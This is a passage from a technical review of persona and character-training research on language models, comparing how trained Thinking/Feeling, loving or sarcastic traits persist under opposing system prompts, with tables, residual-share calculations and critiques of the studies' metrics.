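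The preference test is better evidence for a broad change. The system prompt offers the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without saying which. GLM then judges which one the reply shows. Over 25,000 replies, this gives each trait a score for how often the model chooses it. Training with the loving constitution made the three base models' preferences much more alike, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. It also made the models avoid traits such as arrogance. The constitutions describe only what the model should be like, so training affected more than the behaviour they list. Still, many of the 150 traits are also styles, and no one tested prompted models in the same way.

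A trait that is a general disposition should also appear outside chat. The replication tested the trained models as a simulated office assistant, with a long system prompt, tools and a task that ended with sending an email. It then ran the classifier on the email. F1 fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55, so much of the persona was lost. Introspection helped here too, since the distilled models scored only 0.18–0.26.

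Most of the drop seems to come from the office setup, because the drop was smaller in a follow-up where the model had to draft an email without the tools and the office instructions. The classifier had learned from chat replies and might be worse at classifying emails, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. It's also not obvious that the persona *should* appear in these emails, since a sarcastic person may well write a polite email to a client. The replication didn't test prompted models, so it doesn't show which method would carry over better.

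### Contradictory personas

*Side Effects of Character Training* tests what happens when training and prompting conflict. It uses three versions of Qwen, trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, and gives each one all three personas' constitutions in turn as a system prompt. Each of the nine combinations responds to moral dilemmas. The scores come from *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which language models compare pairs of replies, without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the one that better fits a constitution.

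| Constitution | Variation due to training | Variation due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |

Prompts hardly changed the loving model, but a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour. So whether training outweighs a prompt varies, even with the same base model and training method.

The difference probably has a lot to do with Qwen's earlier training to be helpful and harmless, which is also the preprint's explanation. In the preprint's tests, a misaligned prompt had little effect on the original model, which tended to refuse it. Some of the loving model's resistance may therefore predate character training. Comparing the loving model with the original under the same misaligned prompt would measure what character training adds, which is the reasoning behind the residual share.

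Some evidence here suggests that training can change more than a model's style, in this case for the worse. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original on the misaligned constitution, while the model trained to be misaligned scored 115 above it. Prompting for sarcasm didn't have this effect. The judges treated prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance but found the trained version more subtly harmful. It would help to know whether people agree, since a language model judge may misread dry humour as malice.

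### Coherence and accuracy

Maiya and colleagues also had GLM compare pairs of replies and choose the more coherent one, taking the intended persona into account. The table shows how often GLM chose the fully trained model's reply.

| Full training compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
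| Distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Training clearly wins except against the system prompt on Gemma, where the margin of 6.5 points is about the size of the standard error. Maiya and colleagues think this is because Gemma exaggerates less than the other two models when prompted. If so, the large margins on Llama and Qwen may be partly due to how those models respond to this prompt, and adding a line that asks for a restrained version of the persona might reduce them.

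The judge, GLM, isn't independent either. It wrote the replies that the trained models learned to imitate, so it may prefer replies that resemble its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges. They also kept only the judgements that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. This removes a bias towards whichever reply comes first, but it also discards close calls. If GLM consistently preferred the trained model in 36 pairs out of 100 and the prompted one in 4, and its choice changed with the order in the other 60, the win rate would be 36 out of 40, or 90%.

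Maiya and colleagues ran accuracy benchmarks for three of the personas, and training had little effect on most of the scores. They report that the only notable changes were lower scores with the misaligned persona, which is supposed to give misleading answers. Their figures for Qwen don't quite fit this. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with both. These changes are several times the standard errors. It is odd for a persona that tells hard truths to do worse at avoiding falsehoods, and someone should read the answers to see why.

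### When a persona should give way

Maiya and colleagues call the eight instructions adversarial and count it as a success when the model keeps the persona. But one of them, "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", is a polite request that any user might make. Most users would call it a fault if the remorseful assistant kept apologising after that request. It would be worse if a user asked the sycophantic assistant for a neutral opinion of a business plan and got more flattery.

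For other traits, the purpose of training is to make the model resist instructions to drop them. A company that trains a model to care about its users doesn't want one sentence in a message to switch that off. Whether the model should resist depends mainly on what the user is asking for. Users should usually be able to change its tone, but it should refuse to help frighten someone however they word the request.

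Resistance to prompts can also be an unwanted side effect. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check made models less sensitive to persona prompts. This made their performance on such tasks more robust, but it could also make them worse at staying in character when a user wanted role-play.

Developers can also train this resistance directly. *PersLLM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to express a character's opinions persistently. It builds the training data with a strategy called anti-induction, which is meant to stop the model from simply following the user's lead, and uses an automated form of DPO to make the personalities more specific and less rigid. Automated metrics and expert raters both supported the framework as a whole, but it also uses step-by-step reasoning to build the data, so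 the results don't isolate the effect of anti-induction. Such data could make the results of a test like the one in *Open Character Training* harder to interpret, since a model might keep its persona because it was trained to refuse to drop it, even if the trait was no stronger.

A better test would specify in advance which instructions should change the model's behaviour. For the loving persona, half the instructions might be requests about manner, such as asking for a plain one-sentence answer, and half might be attempts to get cruel advice. The score would be the share of replies that correctly change or stay the same. A model that always changed its behaviour, or never did, would score 50%.

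## Instructions to show the opposite trait: the SPACE experiments

In a benchmark called SPACE (Systematic Personality Analysis and Comprehensive Evaluation), Liu and colleagues told trained models to show the opposite trait, which avoids most of the ambiguity of telling a model to drop its persona. They concluded that such prompts don't readily override a trained tendency. This holds for many of the judgements and choices their models made, but not for the questionnaire, where a short prompt removed almost all of the effect of training.

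### Training towards Thinking and Feeling

Liu and colleagues trained two variants of each of four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B), one towards Thinking and one towards Feeling. Their data come from Machine Mindset, a 2023 project that trained models towards MBTI types, and contain a Thinking reply and a Feeling reply to each of 12,159 instructions. They trained every variant using DPO, with beta set to 1.0 and the reply that fits the target trait as the chosen one. They trained no SFT variants, so the SPACE experiments can't show whether SFT or DPO better withstands an opposing prompt.

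The prompts are short. The Thinking prompt instructs the model to decide "using objective logic and consistency", and the Feeling prompt instead specifies "empathy and personal values". Both instruct the model to apply the preference silently and keep to the task's output format.

Each comparison scores the base model (the original, untrained one) and the trained variant, both with and without the opposing prompt. The models always generate the most probable token.

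### The questionnaire

The table shows the percentage of Feeling answers on the 46-item questionnaire. Liu and colleagues didn't give the prompted questionnaire to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Base | Trained, Feeling | Prompted, Feeling | Trained, Thinking | Prompted, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0 | 82.6 | 93.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1 | 54.3 | 87.0 | 30.4 | 6.5 |
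| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 56.5 | 95.7 | 41.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 58.7 | – | 39.1 | – |

Prompting changed the answers much more than training did. On Llama 3.2 3B, the gap between the Feeling and Thinking scores was about 85 points with prompts and 43 with training. On Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was six times as large with prompts as with training.

With an opposing prompt, the trained Llama 3.2 3B Feeling model fell from 82.6% to 10.9%. The base model scored 8.7% with the same prompt, so training made almost no difference. The residual share puts a number on this:

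$$\text{residual share} = \frac{\text{trained with opposing prompt} - \text{base with that prompt}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

Training raised the number of Feeling answers from 29 to 38 (63.0% to 82.6%). Under the Thinking prompt, the trained model gave five Feeling answers (10.9%) and the base model gave four (8.7%). The residue is therefore one answer out of nine, or about 11%. One more Feeling answer from the trained model under that prompt would have doubled this share, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

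The other five questionnaire comparisons are similar. The residual share was 9% for Llama's Thinking variant, 43% and 25% for Qwen2.5 3B's Feeling and Thinking variants, and zero for both variants of Qwen2.5 7B. Training moved 38 answers across the six variants, and six of those shifts remained under an opposing prompt.

Part of the loss could come from the percentage scale. A fixed change in a model's log-odds makes less difference to a percentage near 0 or 100 than to one near 50, so the same training effect would look smaller under a strong prompt. But this can't explain all of the loss. If the effects of training and prompting had added in log-odds, the trained Llama model would have given about ten Feeling answers under the Thinking prompt instead of five.

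### Judgements and choices

The rest of SPACE puts the models in specific situations. In the machine selection task, the model sees one past reward from one machine and three from another, then chooses which to play. Liu and colleagues record how often it picks the machine with fewer observations. In Circa, the model reads an indirect answer to a question, such as "I'd rather just go to bed", and labels it yes, no, conditional or unclear.

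The next table shows results for the Llama 3.2 3B Feeling variant, with a Thinking prompt as the opposing prompt. All columns except the last give percentages of answers.

| Measure | Base | Trained | Base, opposing prompt | Trained, opposing prompt | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling answers on the questionnaire | 63.0 | 82.6 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 11% |
| Machine with fewer observations | 74.33 | 31.30 | 78.56 | 66.30 | 28% |
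| "Unclear" label on Circa | 23.90 | 72.40 | 3.26 | 33.15 | 62% |

The last two shares come from

$$\frac{66.30 - 78.56}{31.30 - 74.33} = \frac{-12.26}{-43.03} \approx 0.28, \qquad \frac{33.15 - 3.26}{72.40 - 23.90} = \frac{29.89}{48.50} \approx 0.62$$

On Circa, the Thinking prompt more than halved the trained model's use of "unclear", but the trained model still used that label ten times as often as the base model did with the same prompt. In log-odds, the three residual shares are 24%, 34% and 127%. The 127% is for Circa, where the opposing prompt didn't weaken the effect of training by this measure.

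We can check whether this model is typical by calculating the residual share for every comparison in which training moved the score by at least 10 percentage points. We leave out smaller shifts because dividing by a number near zero makes the share erratic.

| Type of test | Comparisons | Median residual share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 3 | 11% | 9% to 43% |
| Interpreting a text | 14 | 101% | 19% to 380% |
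| Individual decisions | 17 | 28% | 0% to 285% |
| Decisions in a dialogue | 8 | 64% | 19% to 549% |

Opposing prompts left the effect of training about intact when the models labelled texts, for instance by the sentiment of a film review, but removed most of it when the models made individual decisions, such as which lottery to play or whether to buy a stock. So although the questionnaire results differ from those on the other tasks, the difference isn't simply between what models claim and what they do.

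Five of the 17 shares for decisions are zero because the opposing prompt sent both the base and the trained model to exactly 0% or 100%, leaving no gap to measure. A share above 100% means that the prompt widened the gap between the two models. In a travel task, for example, a Thinking prompt raised the base Llama 3.2 3B's choice of a faster but more expensive route from 32% to 100%, but raised the Feeling variant's only from 0.5% to 10%.

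The contrast probably arises because the prompts bear directly on the questionnaire. A question about whether the respondent relies more on logic or on feelings almost restates the prompt, so the model can answer by largely repeating it. An instruction to decide by logic has much less bearing on whether a film review is positive. If so, the trained effect may survive on such tasks partly because the prompt didn't really oppose it.

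### What counts as "retained"

Liu and colleagues summarise persistence differently, by comparing two changes from the unprompted base model. One is the change to the trained model, and the other is the change to the trained model with an opposing prompt. They call the result "reversed" if the two changes have opposite signs and "retained" otherwise. Of 138 comparisons across tasks, models and variants, 102 (73.9%) were retained.

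A change of zero counts as retained under this rule. For example, Llama 3.1 8B took the faster route every time in the travel task, with or without training or a prompt, which adds two retained results. Without the 26 changes of zero, 76 of the remaining 112 results are retained, or 67.9%.

The choice of reference is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the way to check whether a training effect remains is to compare the trained and base models under the same prompt. But the retention rule doesn't use the base model's score with the prompt, so it can classify a lost effect as retained or a retained effect as lost, as three cases show.

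| Case | Base | Trained | Base, opposing prompt | Trained, opposing prompt | Label | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circa, "unclear", Llama 3.2 3B Thinking | 23.9 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 | Retained | 19% |
| Riskier lottery, Llama 3.1 8B Feeling | 48.5 | 69.8 | 29.7 | 46.0 | Reversed | 77% |
| Leaving a negotiation, Qwen2.5 3B Feeling | 85.2 | 99.7 | 4.3 | 84.1 | Reversed | 549% |

In the Circa case, the Feeling prompt by itself lowered the base model's score to 5.8%, so the trained model's low score under that prompt is poor evidence that training persisted. (The residual share is a little unfair here too. With the base model already at 5.8%, it couldn't have exceeded 27%.)

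The lottery result counts as reversed because 46.0% is slightly below the original 48.5%. But training had raised the score by 21 points, and 16 of them remained under the opposing prompt. In the negotiation task, the base model almost stopped walking away when given a Thinking prompt, while the Feeling variant still walked away 84% of the time. The rule counts this as a failure to persist, although it is one of the strongest examples of persistence in the study.

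Suppose training had left no trace, so that every trained model, when given an opposing prompt, behaved exactly like the base model with that prompt. Under the rule, about 72 of the 138 results (52%) would still count as "retained". The reported 73.9% should therefore be compared with 52% rather than zero, though it is still well above 52%.

Using the prompted base model as the reference gives a higher figure. In about 92 of the 114 comparisons where training changed the score (81%), the trained model under the opposing prompt still differed from the prompted base model in the direction of its training. This includes 41 of the 42 comparisons that involve interpreting a text. The conclusion that training often still has an effect under an opposing prompt is therefore right, although the published percentage is poor evidence for it.

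This count ignores the size of each difference, so a tenth of a point counts as much as forty points. The comparisons also overlap. One bargaining task reuses 2,272 of the 2,334 opening offers from another, and both record the first action, so the eight results from one nearly duplicate the eight from the other. Liu and colleagues trained each variant with a single random seed and didn't test the retention rate for statistical significance.

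### Prompts that push the same way

A test of opposing instructions should use prompts with opposite effects, but in SPACE the Thinking and Feeling prompts usually moved the base model's score in the same direction. They did so in at least 44 of the 69 combinations of task and model, and moved it in opposite directions in only 14. For example, each prompt cut how often the base Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier lottery from 54% to 23%. The cause may be something both prompts share, such as the request to follow the output format exactly.

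Training was more consistent, but its effects sometimes differed from those of prompting for the same trait. Feeling training made all four models use "unclear" more often on Circa, whereas a Feeling prompt made all four use it less often. At least one of these effects probably has little to do with Feeling. The 62% residual share for that label therefore shows that an effect of training persisted, but not necessarily that the trait did.

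Results for the other three MBTI scales raise the same doubt. Liu and colleagues trained three of the models towards each end of introversion/extraversion, sensing/intuition and judging/perceiving. The introverted, intuitive and perceiving variants all labelled more Circa answers "unclear" than their opposites did and asked for more information about film recommendations, as did the feeling variants. Four supposedly different traits may have produced the same behaviour because the example replies for all of them sound tentative, though this would need checking in the training data.

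Machine selection is the only task where training and prompting for the same trait shifted choices in the same direction in every model. Thinking training and prompts made models choose the less familiar machine more often, and Feeling training and prompts made them choose it less often. This makes it the fairest test of opposition in SPACE. The residual shares for its eight variants range from −27% to 168%, with a median of about 75%, and seven are positive. Liu and colleagues illustrate persistence with Llama 3.2 3B's Feeling variant, whose share of 28% is the second lowest. By their own rule, only five of the eight results count as retained.

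### Preference or ability

Liu and colleagues argue that these effects reflect preferences rather than lost ability, because training barely changed the models' accuracy on three benchmarks. Of 24 changes, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. Prompting reduced accuracy more than training did on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with drops in all six conditions of up to 5.7 points.

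The evidence from GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, is weak. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers counted a response as correct if *any* number in it matched the answer, and the Feeling variant scored 78.4%. When they checked only the last number in each response, the same variant scored 13.1% and the Thinking variant 35.0%. They don't report the base model's score by this stricter method, so it's unclear whether training made the model worse at finishing an answer properly.

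Some of the changes in judgement were also mistakes. The Llama 3.2 3B Feeling variant matched 23.6% of the human annotators' labels in Circa, compared with 58.5% for the base model and 70.5% for the Thinking variant. Someone who wanted a warmer assistant would probably not expect it to get worse at interpreting indirect answers.

### Whether beta explains the weak questionnaire effect

The high beta may explain DPO's small effect on the questionnaire, because the gradient from each pair of replies shrinks sooner when beta is high. Liu and colleagues also ended training when the loss stopped improving by at least 5%, and a high beta could make that happen earlier. This explanation is a conjecture, since they tried only one value of beta.

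This explanation fits Qwen2.5 7B best, because training changed that model little on most tasks. Its Thinking and Feeling variants labelled 63.6% and 67.1% of Circa answers "unclear", and their questionnaire scores were only 15 points apart. The low learning rate of 0.00001 could be responsible instead, or as well.

Training changed Llama 3.2 3B a great deal, so weak training can't be the main reason. The Feeling variant asked for more information about film recommendations in 74.8% of cases and the Thinking variant in 5.9%, a gap of 69 points, compared with 43 on the questionnaire. The reason may instead be that the model learned from written replies to instructions, which aren't much like choosing between two statements. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the reverse pattern in models trained on yes-or-no answers.

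Cho and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for the DPO stage of FATE-5, but their encoder could already control the traits before that stage began, so the experiment doesn't show how far DPO at a low beta would move an ordinary model. Retraining SPACE's Llama 3.2 3B variants at 0.1, with the same pairs and a fixed number of steps, would test the conjecture directly. It would also show whether moving the model further raises the residual share or only the unprompted score.

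### SFT models and Big Five traits

*Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to SPACE that used SFT. It also trained models on the Machine Mindset data and compared them with prompted ones. The models replied to messages from a collection of emotional conversations, and GPT-4o judged what percentage of the replies showed the target trait.

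| Model and target | Base | SFT | Prompt | Weight edit | Weight edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thinking | 36.5 | 61.0 | 30.5 | 62.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Feeling | 63.5 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Thinking | 38.1 | 43.9 | 58.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Feeling | 61.9 | 66.5 | 78.6 | 66.4 | 79.1 |

On Mistral 7B, prompting beat SFT for both traits by a wide margin, just as it beat DPO on SPACE's questionnaire. On the much smaller Qwen model, SFT did better, and the Thinking prompt backfired.

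The weight edit is PALETTE, Hwang and colleagues' own method. It uses 12 incomplete first-person sentences, such as one that begins "I usually feel more persuaded by". For each sentence, the method slightly changes one layer's weights so that the model continues with a word that fits the target trait, here "factual" instead of "emotionally". With these 12 sentences, PALETTE roughly matched SFT on thousands of examples.

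Hwang and colleagues report that a model edited with PALETTE is less likely to shift too far when a prompt asks for the opposite trait. This is further evidence that changing the weights can limit the effect of an opposing prompt. SFT might behave quite differently, since it trains on whole replies, while PALETTE changes a single layer in response to a dozen sentences.

For Big Five traits, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, tested a conflict between a prompt and a change to the model's activations. They first trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell from the activations whether the model was giving an extraverted, agreeable or neurotic answer. Then, while the model wrote a reply under a prompt for one trait, they pushed its activations towards another. At each layer and for each new token, the change to the activation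 $R$ is

$$\Delta = \frac{\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} - b - w^\top R}{\lVert w\rVert}\cdot\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias for the new trait, and $\hat p$ is the probability that the classifier should assign to that trait after the edit. Suppose $\hat p$ is 0.9, which requires a classifier score of about 2.2. If the prompt has left the activation with a score of −1.8, the edit has to raise it by 4.0. If a stronger prompt had left the score at −5.8, the edit would have to raise it by 8.0. If the classifier already detects the new trait, the method makes no edit.

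The edits could override the prompt. A Llama 3.1 8B model prompted to be extraverted wrote about Venice in anxious language after it was edited towards neuroticism. Ju and colleagues report that their method had a higher success rate than two earlier editing methods, with little loss of accuracy on MMLU.

This doesn't show that a trained trait would persist under an opposing prompt in the same way. The edit grows with the strength of the prompt, while the change from SFT or DPO is fixed before anyone writes the opposing prompt. The test also switches between different traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, rather than between the two ends of one trait. A person can be both outgoing and anxious, so the prompt and the edit don't always contradict each other.

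SPACE's introverted variants are closer to a Big Five test, because the MBTI's extraversion scale resembles the Big Five trait of the same name. Llama 3.2 3B's introverted variant labelled 78.5% of Circa answers "unclear". A prompt for extraversion reduced this to 10.7%, compared with 0.6% for the base model with the same prompt, so the residual share is about 18%. The residual share is 48% for requests for more information about films. These variants were also trained with DPO at a beta of 1.0.

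There seems to be no published test of an opposing prompt on a model trained towards one end of a Big Five trait by SFT alone. BIG5-CHAT's SFT models are unsuitable for this test because they are trait-conditioned. The easiest way to begin would be to run SFT on the chosen replies from SPACE's pairs. The prompts, tasks and base scores already exist, so each model would need only two more training runs.
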